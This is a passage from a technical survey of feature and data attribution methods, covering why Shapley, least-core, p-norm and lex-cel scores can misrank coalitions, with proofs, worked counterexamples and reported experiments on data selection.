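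Summing least-core scores still ranks some coalitions wrongly. Adding a distractor to the first useful feature raises the utility from 6 to 11, while adding it to all four useful features lowers the utility from 100 to 45. No single score for the distractor can match both changes. Its Shapley score is positive and matches only the increase, while its least-core score is negative and matches only the decrease.

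The scores are also difficult to compute because the problem has a constraint for every coalition. Yan and Procaccia show that sampling a number of coalitions proportional to n is enough to satisfy most of the constraints with high probability. But satisfying most constraints does not determine the scores. Kera and colleagues found that sampling made harmful features harder to identify, even when useful ones remained easy to find. They propose a smooth version, the entropic least core, which replaces the largest shortfall with η log Σ exp(shortfall/η). It has a unique solution for every η > 0 and approaches the nucleolus as η shrinks. In their tests using all coalitions, it ranked distractors by harm more accurately than the egalitarian least core.

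Evidence from data valuation is mixed. Yan and Procaccia removed training examples in order of score and retrained the model. With the same limited number of utility evaluations, the least core did clearly better than two Shapley estimators on synthetic data and slightly better on images of dogs and fish. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core* repeated the experiments and also found the least core better at identifying the most valuable examples, but accuracy on the image data differed by only 0.2 to 0.5%. However, the better Shapley estimator's detection rate for mislabelled examples was about 50% higher than the least core's.

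### Fitting an additive function in other norms

Li and colleagues noticed that the least core is also a way of approximating U by an additive function. Because the total is fixed, a lower limit on the scores in S is an upper limit on the scores outside S. The least core therefore bounds the approximation error from both sides, but efficiency makes one of the bounds uneven. They removed efficiency and this unevenness, and arrived at the p-norm attribution value:

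minimise Σ |b + Σ xᵢ − U(S)|^p over b and x₁ to xₙ,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S and the inner sum over the members of S. The fitted weights xᵢ are the scores. A larger p penalises large errors more heavily, and for p = ∞ the method minimises the single largest error. If several solutions are equally good, it takes the one whose scores have the smallest sum of squares.

At p = 2 this is ordinary least squares, and the scores are the Banzhaf value. At p = 1 the method violates consistency. For example, if U(∅) = 0, U({1}) = 3, U({2}) = 2 and U({1,2}) = 1, the scores are (0, 0). Adding a third player who always contributes 1 should give (0, 0, 1), but the method gives (0, 0, 0).

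By Theorem 4.3 in Li and colleagues' paper, the value satisfies consistency, symmetry, monotonicity and invariance to added constants for every p above 1, including ∞. With more than two players, it is linear only at p = 2. The proof for finite p uses the fact that, in any best fit, the errors raised to the power p − 1 with their signs kept must sum to zero over the coalitions that contain a given player. A linear value satisfying these axioms would be a semivalue, and a first test function shows that with three players it would have to be the Banzhaf value. A second test function has U(∅) = U({3}) = −4, U({1,2}) = 8, and all other utilities 0. Its Banzhaf scores are (4, 4, −2), and the errors on the four coalitions containing player 3 are 1, 1, 1 and −3. The condition on the errors then requires 3 = 3^(p−1), so p = 2.

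For p = ∞, the family of functions used in the proof also shows a reversal. Let {1}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} have utility 4, let {2} and {3} have utility 3, and let {1,2} and {1,3} have utility t. The scores are (2, 1, 1) for every t from 3 to 5, but {2,3} is better than {1,2} when t = 3 and worse when t = 5. Like the Shapley value, this nonlinear value can therefore give the same scores for opposite rankings.

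The OR and AND functions show that all the nonlinear methods above share the defect. In both functions, feature 3 adds 1/3 to every coalition it joins. By consistency, feature 3 scores 1/3, and features 1 and 2 score what they would in the two-feature function left after removing it. With two features, every p-norm fit with p > 1 has errors of equal size on all four coalitions, so features 1 and 2 each score 1/3 under both OR and AND, regardless of p. The egalitarian least core gives the same scores, because symmetry and efficiency divide the remaining 2/3 equally between features 1 and 2.

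This argument doesn't use linearity. Any attribution value that satisfies consistency, symmetry and efficiency gives OR and AND the scores (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so it cannot rank {1,2} and {1,3} correctly for both.

### Results on trained models

Li and colleagues compared the methods by inclusion AUC on 12 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a gradient-boosted model of five decision trees and averaged the results over 100 inputs. For classifiers, the utility was the model's raw score for a randomly chosen class. The six nonlinear methods were the egalitarian least core and the p-norm values for p = 1.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and ∞. The 11 linear methods were the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, which belong to a family of semivalues that includes the Shapley value and can shift weight towards small or large coalitions.

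| Dataset | Features | Best nonlinear method | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPSP | 32 | 10.82 (p = 10) | 10.32 | 10.28 |
| FOTP | 51 | 33.68 (p = 10) | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| wave_energy | 48 | 18.09 (p = 5) | 17.77 | 17.65 |
| jannis | 54 | 27.27 (p = 5) | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| spambase | 57 | 26.74 (p = 5) | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| superconduct | 81 | 31.95 (least core) | 31.58 | 31.64 |
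| letter | 16 | 2.59 (p = 10) | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| pendigits | 16 | 4.84 (p = 5) | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| EES | 14 | 4.40 (p = 5) | 4.35 | 4.44 |
| WQW | 11 | 2.89 (p = 5) | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| elevators | 18 | 8.15 (least core) | 8.01 | 8.12 |
| credit | 10 | 3.38 (p = 2.5) | 3.37 | 3.36 |

The best nonlinear method wins on ten datasets, and a Beta Shapley value wins on spambase and EES. The gap is large on some datasets, such as jannis, but only 0.01 on credit. A user would also have to know in advance which method to choose. Since the Banzhaf value is the p-norm value at p = 2, comparing each nonlinear method with it shows more clearly what nonlinearity contributes.

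| Method | Better than Banzhaf | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| p = 2.5 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| p = 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| p = ∞ | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Egalitarian least core | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Nonlinearity alone does not explain the improvement, because the value at p = 1.5 is nonlinear and almost always worse. A moderate extra penalty on large errors seems to help, while considering only the largest error usually hurts. On the six datasets with more than 30 features, the nonlinear methods are at a slight disadvantage because Li and colleagues estimated their values from 1,000 sampled coalitions per feature but computed the linear values exactly.

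The experiments on the six smaller datasets used the utilities of all coalitions, which are enough to find the best order without any attribution scores. The highest AUC of an order that reaches a coalition S is U(S) plus the highest AUC of an order that reaches S minus one of its members, so one can compute it for every coalition, starting from the empty one. With 18 features, there are 262,144 coalitions. The published comparison does not include this optimum, so it shows which methods are better but not how close any of them comes to the best order.

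In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues optimise the ranking objective more directly. They include each feature with its own probability and adjust the probabilities step by step, so that the selected features have high utility and the rest have low utility. At each step, the gradient measures how much a small increase in each probability would help, and the method combines these gradients into scores. The scores satisfy all the axioms for semivalues on a fixed number of players except linearity. On decision trees, the method did significantly better than the linear values on both the insertion and deletion metrics.

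### Limits on any method with one score per feature

Even a better attribution method could not guarantee a correct ranking if subsets are ranked in the usual way, by adding up the scores xᵢ of their features. The OR function is a counterexample. {1} has utility 2/3 and {3} has utility 1/3, so a correct ranking needs x₁ > x₃. But {2,3} has utility 1 and {1,2} has utility 2/3, so it also needs x₂ + x₃ > x₁ + x₂, which means x₃ > x₁. No scores satisfy both conditions, even if chosen with full knowledge of the utility function.

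This rules out adding up scores, but a more complicated rule might still recover the ranking from them. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result from topology, limits such rules too. It states that any continuous function that assigns m numbers to each point of an m-dimensional sphere assigns the same m numbers to some pair of opposite points. For example, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth's surface has the same temperature and air pressure.

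For n players, the utility functions with U(∅) = 0 form a space of 2^n − 1 dimensions. With two or more players, this is at least n + 1, so the space contains an n-dimensional sphere centred on the zero function, on which U and −U are opposite points. If the n scores change continuously with the utilities, some non-zero U and its opposite −U must have the same scores. But −U reverses the order of any two subsets that have different utilities under U.

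This pair may be unrealistic, since U and −U cannot both be monotone unless U is zero. With three or more players, a similar argument gives two monotone functions. Consider the functions K whose utilities add up to zero within each coalition size. There are n sizes and each imposes one condition, so these functions form a space of 2^n − 1 − n dimensions. This is at least n + 1 when n ≥ 3, so the functions K whose squared utilities add up to 1 include an n-dimensional sphere. We apply the attribution value to |S| + ¼K(S) for each K on this sphere. By the theorem, there is some K for which

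|S| + ¼K(S) and |S| − ¼K(S)

have the same scores. Since K is not zero everywhere and adds up to zero within each size, it is positive on some coalition and negative on another of the same size. The first coalition is better under one function and worse under the other. Both functions are monotone, because K always lies between −1 and 1, so a joining player adds at least 1 − ½ = ½. Starting from |S|/n and using a smaller multiple of K also keeps all utilities between 0 and 1.

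The argument holds for any number of scores up to 2^n − n − 2. With 2^n − n − 1 scores, a continuous method can correctly compare any two subsets of the same size by recording how far each subset's utility is from the average for its size. Ten features require 1,013 scores, so neither ten feature scores nor 55 scores for features and pairs are enough.

Semivalues are continuous because they are linear. The p-norm values for finite p > 1 are continuous because each fit has a unique solution that changes gradually as the utilities change. The ∞-norm value and the egalitarian least core are also continuous, by standard results on linear programs, so the argument covers all the nonlinear methods in Li and colleagues' comparison.

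Discontinuous attribution methods can avoid the problem. There are only finitely many ways to order the 2^n coalitions, so one could number the orderings and use the number of the correct one as a score. That single score would determine how any two coalitions compare. But it would only encode the ranking, not measure how much a feature contributes, and a tiny change in one utility could change it completely.

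### Ranking features from an ordering of coalitions

Lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence, is a discontinuous method that does have a simple interpretation. It uses only the order of the coalitions by utility, not the size of the differences. It groups coalitions with equal utility into classes, from best to worst, and counts how many coalitions in each class contain a given feature. The feature with the higher count in the best class ranks first. If two features tie, their counts in the next class decide, and so on. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) gives the formal definition.

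Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social Ranking for Feature Selection*, apply lex-cel to an example with three features, where features 2 and 3 are strongly correlated. The utility is 10 for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, 7 for {2}, {3} and {2,3}, and 0 for {1}. Lex-cel ranks feature 1 first because it belongs to all three coalitions with utility 10, while features 2 and 3 each belong to two. The Shapley scores are (2, 4, 4), which put feature 1 last. Selecting the top two features gives a utility of 10 with lex-cel and 7 with the Shapley value. Selecting only one gives a utility of 0 with lex-cel, which picks feature 1, and 7 with the Shapley value.

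Lex-cel also distinguishes OR from AND. Under OR, feature 3 belongs to all three coalitions with utility 1, so it ranks first. Under AND, only the full coalition has utility 1, and {1,2} has the next-highest utility, so features 1 and 2 rank above feature 3. In both cases, the top two features form a best pair, but the top single feature is wrong.

This pattern arises because, if U is monotone, the best coalition without feature i is the one that contains all the other features. Lex-cel therefore ranks i above j whenever removing i lowers the full coalition's utility more than removing j does. If all these losses differ, lex-cel gives the same order as leave-one-out, which is a linear value. Gourvès and colleagues use this fact to approximate lex-cel from the coalitions that lack one feature. For monotone functions without ties, lex-cel has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because its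 ranking depends only on the largest coalitions.

Gourvès and colleagues justify lex-cel with four axioms that together determine it:

- Symmetry: interchangeable features rank equally.
- Strict desirability: if i always does at least as well as j with the same partners, and sometimes better, then i ranks above j.
- Coalitional anonymity: only the positions of coalitions that contain exactly one of i and j matter, and not their sizes or other members.
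- Independence from the worst set: dividing the worst class further does not overturn a strict ranking.

The third axiom explains why the method loses information about partners. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) states formally that a feature's lex-cel score counts its appearances at each position, regardless of its partners. A variant called L⁽¹⁾ also gives priority to smaller coalitions. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) notes that lex-cel always gives a consistent ranking, whereas a majority rule can produce cycles. Such a rule places i above j if i does better than j with most sets of partners.

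In experiments, Gourvès and colleagues kept the k highest-ranked features of each input fixed, perturbed the rest 1,000 times, and measured the prediction error. Lex-cel did better than SHAP on most datasets, especially in regression tasks and for larger k. The approximation based on the largest coalitions was less accurate than full lex-cel but still more accurate than SHAP. Features score well in these tests if keeping them together preserves the model's prediction, which favors a method based on large coalitions.

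### Linearity, anonymity and compression

Fried offers a different diagnosis and blames anonymity, the requirement that the scores do not depend on how the players are labelled. For semivalues, this forces the members of a group to share its dividend equally. A weighted Shapley value gives each player i a positive weight λᵢ and divides each dividend in proportion to the weights:

φᵢ = Σ d_T × λᵢ / (sum of the weights in T),

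where the sum runs over all groups T that contain i. These values are linear and efficient, but they satisfy anonymity only if all the weights are equal.

With weights 2, 1 and 1, the scores are (2/9, 4/9, 1/3) for OR and (4/9, 2/9, 1/3) for AND, so a single weighted value distinguishes the two functions, but it does not always order the features well. Sorting by score gives 2, 3, 1 for OR, which is one of the best orders, and 1, 3, 2 for AND, which is one of the worst.

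Fried proves that all the positive weighted Shapley values together determine the whole utility function, whereas all semivalues leave most of its dimensions undetermined when n is large. The proof fixes player i's weight at 1 and gives every other player j the weight t × 2^j. Player i's share of a group's dividend is then 1/(1 + tW), where W is the sum of the powers of two for the other members. Every group containing i has a different W, because each whole number has only one binary expansion. Each group's share therefore varies differently with t, so the scores at enough values of t determine each dividend.

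However, this requires many score vectors. Each new vector adds at most n − 1 independent numbers, because efficiency fixes its total. For ten players, at least 114 vectors are needed to determine all 1,023 utilities. Recovering the utilities from the scores is also sensitive to rounding error. With only six players, ordinary floating-point arithmetic missed six of the 63 dimensions. Any single weighted value still has a null space of 2^n − 1 − n dimensions, so dropping anonymity helps only if one also keeps many more numbers.

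For comparisons between coalitions, the most basic cause of failure is therefore compression into n numbers. It affects all continuous values, including nonlinear and non-anonymous ones. *TreeGrad-Ranker* attributes its impossibility result to linearity, but its intuitive explanation is that 2^n numbers are reduced to n. Linearity does make the failure more extensive. With the Shapley value and three or more players, every score vector is compatible with both orders of almost every pair of coalitions. The Borsuk–Ulam argument guarantees only that each continuous method fails in at least one case, so a nonlinear method might fail less often.

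Compression is not an obstacle to finding the best order, because an order of n features fits into n numbers. A method could search for the order with the highest inclusion AUC and give its first feature the score n, the next n − 1, and so on. This would be correct for every utility function, but a symmetric value cannot always do it. The best orders for the OR function are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, with feature 3 in the middle. Any symmetric value gives features 1 and 2 the same score, so feature 3's score cannot lie between theirs. Dropping linearity while keeping symmetry, as Li and colleagues do, therefore cannot guarantee the best order either.

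## Utility functions for which the scores rank correctly

Tian and colleagues respond to the impossibility results by arguing that real utility functions are not arbitrary. Supporting this argument requires a condition under which the scores provably rank correctly, and evidence that real utility functions meet it. Additivity is the simplest such condition, and several weaker conditions provide part of the same guarantee.

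### Scores as the weights of an additive fit

The Shapley value is the result of fitting an additive function to U by weighted least squares. The fit minimises

Σ ω(s) × [U(S) − U(∅) − Σ xᵢ]², with ω(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S except ∅ and N, s is the size of S, and the weights xᵢ of all players must add up to U(N) − U(∅). The weights ω(s) appear in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023). They favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a single-player coalition counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. By contrast, the least-squares fit that gives the Banzhaf value, the p-norm fit with p = 2, has equal weights and no constraint on the total. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits that result to Hammer and Holzman.

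The Shapley fit gives slightly different weights without the constraint and with a free constant in place of U(∅). Li and colleagues note that each semivalue equals the weights of such a free fit plus the same amount for every player. In the voting example, the free fit gives the three parties weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the Shapley scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are each 1/3 lower. This shift doesn't affect the order of the players or the comparison of equal-sized coalitions, but it can affect comparisons between coalitions of different sizes. For example, neither party 1 alone nor parties 2 and 3 together can pass the bill. The free fit gives both coalitions a total of 1, but their Shapley scores total 2/3 and 1/3.

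If an additive function A is within r of U on every coalition, then A correctly ranks any two coalitions whose A values differ by more than 2r. When A(S) > A(T) + 2r, we have U(S) ≥ A(S) − r > A(T) + r ≥ U(T). By the same argument, the k players with the highest weights in A have a utility within 2r of the best coalition of size k, and sorting players by weight gives an inclusion AUC within 2r(n − 1) of the highest possible.

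The constant in A cancels in every comparison, so we can choose it to make r as small as possible. With that choice, 2r is the range (largest value minus smallest) of the difference between U(S) and the summed scores. The table shows this for the example from Hama and colleagues, in which the features are worth 3, 2 and 1 alone and features 1 and 2 overlap by 1.5.

| Coalition | Utility | Sum of scores | Difference |
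|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| {1} | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| {2,3} | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| {1,2} | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The differences range from 0 to 0.75, so the scores correctly rank any two subsets whose summed scores differ by more than 0.75. This covers 25 of the 28 pairs and proves that feature 1 is the best single feature. The other three pairs are {2} and {3}, which the scores rank correctly; {1} and {2,3}, which really do tie; and {1,2} and {1,3}, which the scores rank wrongly.

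Because r is a maximum over all 2^n coalitions, a sample of them can show that r is large but not that it is small. The p-norm fit with p = ∞ minimises r and so gives the widest guarantee, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it usually ranked features worse than the Banzhaf value did.

*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well several additive fits predict a model's accuracy. On subsets held out from the fitting, the average absolute error was 0.25 for a direct linear regression, 0.30 for the Banzhaf value and 1.15 for the Shapley value. Since r is at least as large as the average error, a comparison would need a gap of more than 0.5, 0.6 or 2.3 respectively to be certain. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so an average error above 1 suggests that much of the Shapley error comes from noise in the estimated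 values. Even for the regression, the guarantee would cover few of the comparisons that people care about.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure the misfit for each player, whereas r is a single number that doesn't identify which players cause it. They treat the coalitions as corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one player, so each marginal contribution belongs to an edge. For player i, they keep i's marginal contributions and put zero on all other edges. They then find the function vᵢ on the corners whose differences along the edges are closest to these values in the least-squares sense. Stern and Tettenhorst proved that vᵢ(N) − vᵢ(∅) is i's Shapley value. The remaining mismatch on the edges is i's Shapley residual.

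The residual is zero exactly when feature i adds the same amount to every coalition. For example, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both predict 3 at the input (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent with mean zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. Every feature has a zero residual in the first model, but only feature 1 does in the second. The residual of the pair {2,3} in the second model, which is the sum of its members' residuals, is also zero, so these two features interact only with each other.

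If two coalitions differ only in players with zero residuals, the difference in their summed scores is exactly the difference in their utilities, so the scores are guaranteed to rank those two correctly. Large residuals are a warning that the scores may be wrong, but they don't show in which direction. For example, the OR function is |S|/3 + ⅓U₁₂ and the AND function is |S|/3 − ⅓U₁₂. Residuals are linear in U and are zero for additive functions such as |S|/3, so the residuals of OR and AND differ only in sign. The two functions therefore have the same residual sizes as well as the same scores.

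Kumar and colleagues tested the residuals on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light reading at 10 o'clock, knowing the light level raises the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two changes, +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04, which makes light look unimportant even though its residual is large.

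Correlated features also produce residuals when U(S) is the expected output given the features in S. For the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a correlation of α between the features, the scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have size 2α, so the utility function is not additive even though the model is. Computing the residuals requires all 2^n utilities, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features.

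### Clean and mislabelled data

Some guarantees don't require the utility function to be close to additive. Wang and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem for comparing datasets, also proved two such guarantees for selection. The first, Theorem 4, concerns a dataset with k clean examples and some bad ones, such as mislabelled examples. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility, whatever else is in the training set, then no set of k examples has higher utility than the k with the highest Shapley values.

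The proof has two steps. For any players i and j, collecting terms in the Shapley formula gives

φⱼ − φᵢ = Σ (positive weight) × [U(S ∪ {j}) − U(S ∪ {i})],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither. If j is clean and i is bad, no term is negative, so every clean example scores at least as high as every bad one. Next, take any coalition of size k and replace its bad examples with the missing clean ones, one at a time. No replacement lowers utility, so the clean set is at least as good as the coalition we started with. Ties do no harm. If φᵢ = φⱼ, every term is zero, so the two examples are interchangeable.

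The theorem covers only one size and doesn't address how to choose among the clean examples. If we add a useless fourth player to the OR function, players 1, 2 and 3 count as clean and player 4 as bad. The scores correctly identify {1,2,3} as the best coalition of size 3, but they still don't show that {1,3} is a better pair than {1,2}.

Wang and colleagues tested this by flipping labels. They used training sets of 200 examples and estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 utilities. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and highest utility. With no flipped labels, the examples with the highest Shapley values did at best slightly better than the average random subset, and clearly worse than the best one. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best random subset. The results were similar for logistic regression and a small neural network.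 This fits the theorem and helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether Shapley values are good for selection. The scores work well for removing bad data but are much less reliable for choosing among data of similar quality.

### Monotone transformations of additive functions

Theorem 6 covers every size at once. It applies to utility functions of the form

U(S) = f(b + Σ wᵢ),

where the sum runs over the members of S and f never decreases. Wang and colleagues call these monotonically transformed modular functions. The function f can be a curve that flattens out, as accuracy often does, or a sudden jump. For any such function and any k, the k players with the highest Shapley values form a best coalition of size k.

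If wⱼ ≥ wᵢ, then U(S ∪ {j}) ≥ U(S ∪ {i}) for every S, so φⱼ ≥ φᵢ by the same formula. The scores therefore rank the players by weight, apart from harmless ties, and the k largest weights give the largest sum and so the largest utility. Adding players from highest score to lowest also gives a best coalition at every size, so no other order has a higher inclusion AUC.

It does not answer the comparison question. Suppose four players have weights 5, 1, 3 and 2. Let w(S) be the total weight of S, and let U(S) be 0.01 × w(S), plus 1 if w(S) is at least 2. Player 2 never changes whether a coalition reaches the threshold, and each of the other players can reach it alone. Players 1, 3 and 4 therefore share the bonus of 1 equally.

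| Player | Weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.353 |

The scores have the same order as the weights, so the features with the highest scores form the best coalition of each size. But {1,2} has a higher utility than {3,4} (1.06 versus 1.05) and a lower summed score (0.39 versus 0.72). The summed score includes two thirds of the bonus for {3,4} and only one third for {1,2}, although both coalitions receive all of it.

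The scores are still reliable for some comparisons. If we can pair the members of two equal-sized coalitions, S and T, so that each member of S scores at least as high as its partner in T, then S has at least as much total weight as T and so at least as much utility. No such pairing exists for {1,2} and {3,4}.

#### From one validation example to many

Some machine learning models have utility functions of this form. A kernel classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the new input. If the utility is 1 when the prediction for a particular validation example is correct and 0 otherwise, each training example has a fixed weight, positive if its label matches the validation example's label and negative if it doesn't. The prediction is correct when these weights sum to at least zero.

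People usually measure accuracy on many validation examples, though, and the weights differ from one example to the next. The average of several transformed additive functions generally isn't a transformed additive function. If there is one validation example from each of the sources A, B and C, for instance, the utility for each example is a threshold on a sum of weights, but the average of the three is the OR function. The previous section showed that no set of weights puts the OR function's coalitions in the right order, so it does not have the required form.

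### Predicting whether selection will work

Few real utility functions have exactly this form, so Wang and colleagues measure how close a given one comes. They fit a transformed additive function to a sample of utilities, using a neural network with a linear layer for the weights and a second part, constrained to be increasing, that represents f. The fitting residual is the mean squared error of this fit divided by the variance of U. A low residual suggests that selection by Shapley value will work well. The method reuses the utilities from the Shapley estimation, 32,000 for fitting and 8,000 for testing, so it requires no further training runs.

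To test the heuristic, Wang and colleagues made 200 versions of each dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. They selected 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the examples and measured how far the selection fell short of the best random subset, as a fraction of the gap between the best and average random subsets. The shortfall was consistently small when the residual was low. When the residual was high, the results varied widely, as expected, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They caution that the heuristic works for versions of one dataset that differ in quality, and that residuals from different domains may not be comparable. Because they varied quality by flipping labels, the experiment doesn't show how well the residual predicts success among datasets that are all clean.

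They also relate the residual to how stable U is under small changes. Start with a random coalition S and switch each player in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2 to get a second coalition S′. The consistency index is the correlation between U(S) and U(S′). Theorem 8 states that the best fit has a residual of at most

(1 − index) / (1 − ρ²).

This bound holds even for a plain additive fit, so it doesn't show any benefit from the transformation f. It is also too weak to show that a fit is good. The index never exceeds ρ, its value for an additive function, so the bound is always at least 1/(1 + ρ), which is more than one half. At ρ = 0.3, the highest value in the experiments, the bound is at least 0.77.

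A better bound is easy to derive. Let R be the share of the variance of U that the best additive fit misses. Switching players preserves a fraction ρ of the covariance from the additive part and at most ρ² from the rest, so the index is at most ρ(1 − R) + ρ²R. Rearranging gives

R ≤ (ρ − index) / [ρ(1 − ρ)].

For the OR function, this gives the true value, 1/4, whereas Theorem 8 gives 0.83 at ρ = 0.3. The AND function also has R = 1/4. In the experiments, the index did correlate strongly with the residual and selection performance.

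### Diminishing returns and curvature

Chi and colleagues instead assume that U(∅) = 0, that utility never falls when a player joins, and that a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows. Player i then adds the most, U({i}), when it joins first and the least, U(N) − U(N without i), when it joins last. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest ratio, across players, of a player's least contribution to its greatest. It is 0 for additive functions and 1 if some player adds nothing when it joins last.

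Their Theorem 4.4 states that for any semivalue, the k top-scoring players have at least (1 − c)² times the utility of the best coalition of size k. That is 81% for c = 0.1 and 25% for c = 0.5. To see why, let S be the selected coalition and T the best one. Every marginal contribution of i lies between (1 − c)U({i}) and U({i}), and so does the score φᵢ, which is an average of them. Therefore

U(S) ≥ (1 − c) Σ U({i}) over S
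≥ (1 − c) Σ φᵢ over S
≥ (1 − c) Σ φᵢ over T
≥ (1 − c)² Σ U({i}) over T
≥ (1 − c)² U(T).

The third step holds because S contains the highest scores. The last step holds because, with diminishing returns, a group of players is worth at most the sum of what each player is worth alone.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer the Shapley value. Picking the players with the highest U({i}) requires only n utilities, and the proof can then skip the steps that involve φ, which gives a better guarantee of 1 − c. The bound is also uninformative when a dataset contains redundant examples. In the OR function, feature 1 adds 2/3 when it joins first and nothing when it joins last, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero, even though the worst pair that the tied scores allow achieves two thirds of the best utility. In a large training set, most examples change little when they join last, so c will usually be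 close to 1. Chi and colleagues describe the bound as more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

Chi and colleagues tested this by making training examples more alike, averaging the features of examples in the same class. As the averaging went from none to complete, the mean accuracy of selection by Shapley value fell from 0.738 to 0.595, and accuracy fell similarly for Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values. They used similarity as a proxy for curvature, which they did not compute. Averaging also changes the data that the model learns from, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with ranking.

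They also computed the best possible order by dynamic programming, which shows how much room for improvement there is. The table compares this order with the best of nine existing methods, one of which was random selection.

| Dataset | Mean accuracy, best order | Best existing method | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.741 | Beta Shapley | 9.6% |
| nomao | 0.842 | Shapley | 12.0% |
| bbc-embeddings | 0.698 | Shapley | 23.8% |
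| MiniBooNE | 0.753 | Shapley | 9.3% |
| digits | 0.177 | AME | 17.2% |
| election | 0.549 | Influence function | 17.5% |
| electricity | 0.681 | Beta Shapley | 9.7% |
| fried | 0.736 | Random | 8.4% |

Semivalues were the best existing choice on five of the eight datasets, but they were still 9 to 24% below the optimum.

Chi and colleagues' own method replaces the additive fit with one that accounts for redundancy. It counts a validation example as covered if the selected data include a sufficiently similar example with the same label, and at each step it adds the training example that newly covers the most validation examples. Its average error in predicting accuracy was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for linear regression. With 500 selected examples, however, its average accuracy was only slightly higher than that of Beta Shapley values, at 0.828 compared with 0.821.

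### One set of scores for each validation example

Tian and colleagues keep the Shapley value but compute it separately for each validation example, so that the scores reflect the different roles of the training examples. In one dataset, they found two training examples that had the same Shapley value for overall accuracy (0.0036), but their scores on the individual validation examples had a correlation of only 0.18.

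They call a utility function (ε, δ)-Shapley-informative at size m if some function f, applied to the summed scores, gives the utility to within ε for all but a fraction δ of the coalitions of that size. This is less demanding than the guarantee based on r, because f need not be linear and some coalitions can be exceptions. It also guarantees less, because a coalition chosen for its high scores is atypical and may be one of the exceptions.

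#### The consistent-player assumption

For a single validation example, the utility is 1 if the model's prediction is correct and 0 if not. Tian and colleagues assume that each training example is consistent, meaning that a good one sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one but never the reverse, and a bad one does the opposite or nothing. In one dataset, they sampled 10,000 marginal contributions for each training-validation pair. The median violation rate among training examples was 0.025%, and the highest was 0.16%. A marginal contribution of zero can never violate the assumption, so the rate among contributions that change a prediction is higher.

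Under the assumption, coalitions that predict correctly have a higher summed score on average than those that do not. Tian and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the summed score separates the two groups, with an error rate of at most

δ = exp(−γ² / [8V + (4/3)φ_max γ]).

Here γ is the difference between the two groups' average summed scores, V is the variance of the summed score over random coalitions, and φ_max is the largest absolute score.

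This bound is weak. If a fraction p of coalitions predict correctly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that γ² is at most V/[p(1 − p)], so δ is at least exp(−1/[8p(1 − p)]). For p = ½ this is 0.61, which is worse than a coin toss. The proof also has a gap, because it applies an inequality for independent variables after conditioning on whether the prediction is correct, which makes the variables dependent. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

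#### Combining the scores

If the thresholds were known, one could look for the coalition that reaches as many of them as possible. Estimating a threshold for every validation example would take too many utilities, so Tian and colleagues treat the thresholds as random. Their method, NASH (Non-linear Aggregation of SHapley-informative components), chooses the coalition M of a given size that maximises

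Σ F(summed scores of M for validation example v),

where the sum runs over all validation examples v and F(x) = −exp(−λx). This function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, so raising a low total counts for more than raising a high one. If F were linear, linearity of the Shapley value would turn the sum back into the ordinary Shapley score for overall accuracy.

The method adds one training example at a time, always the one that increases the sum the most. It needs no extra training runs, because each trained model already makes a prediction for every validation example. Once the scores were available, selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took about 53 seconds with 5,000 validation examples.

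In the main experiments, which included logistic regression on small datasets and fine-tuning of the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH did better than both random selection and plain Data Shapley at every selection size. Plain Data Shapley was sometimes worse than random. It improved when Tian and colleagues added label noise, as Wang and colleagues' results would predict, but NASH still did better. NASH also improved selection by other semivalues, although those that give most weight to large coalitions still did poorly. The additional experiments mostly showed the same pattern.

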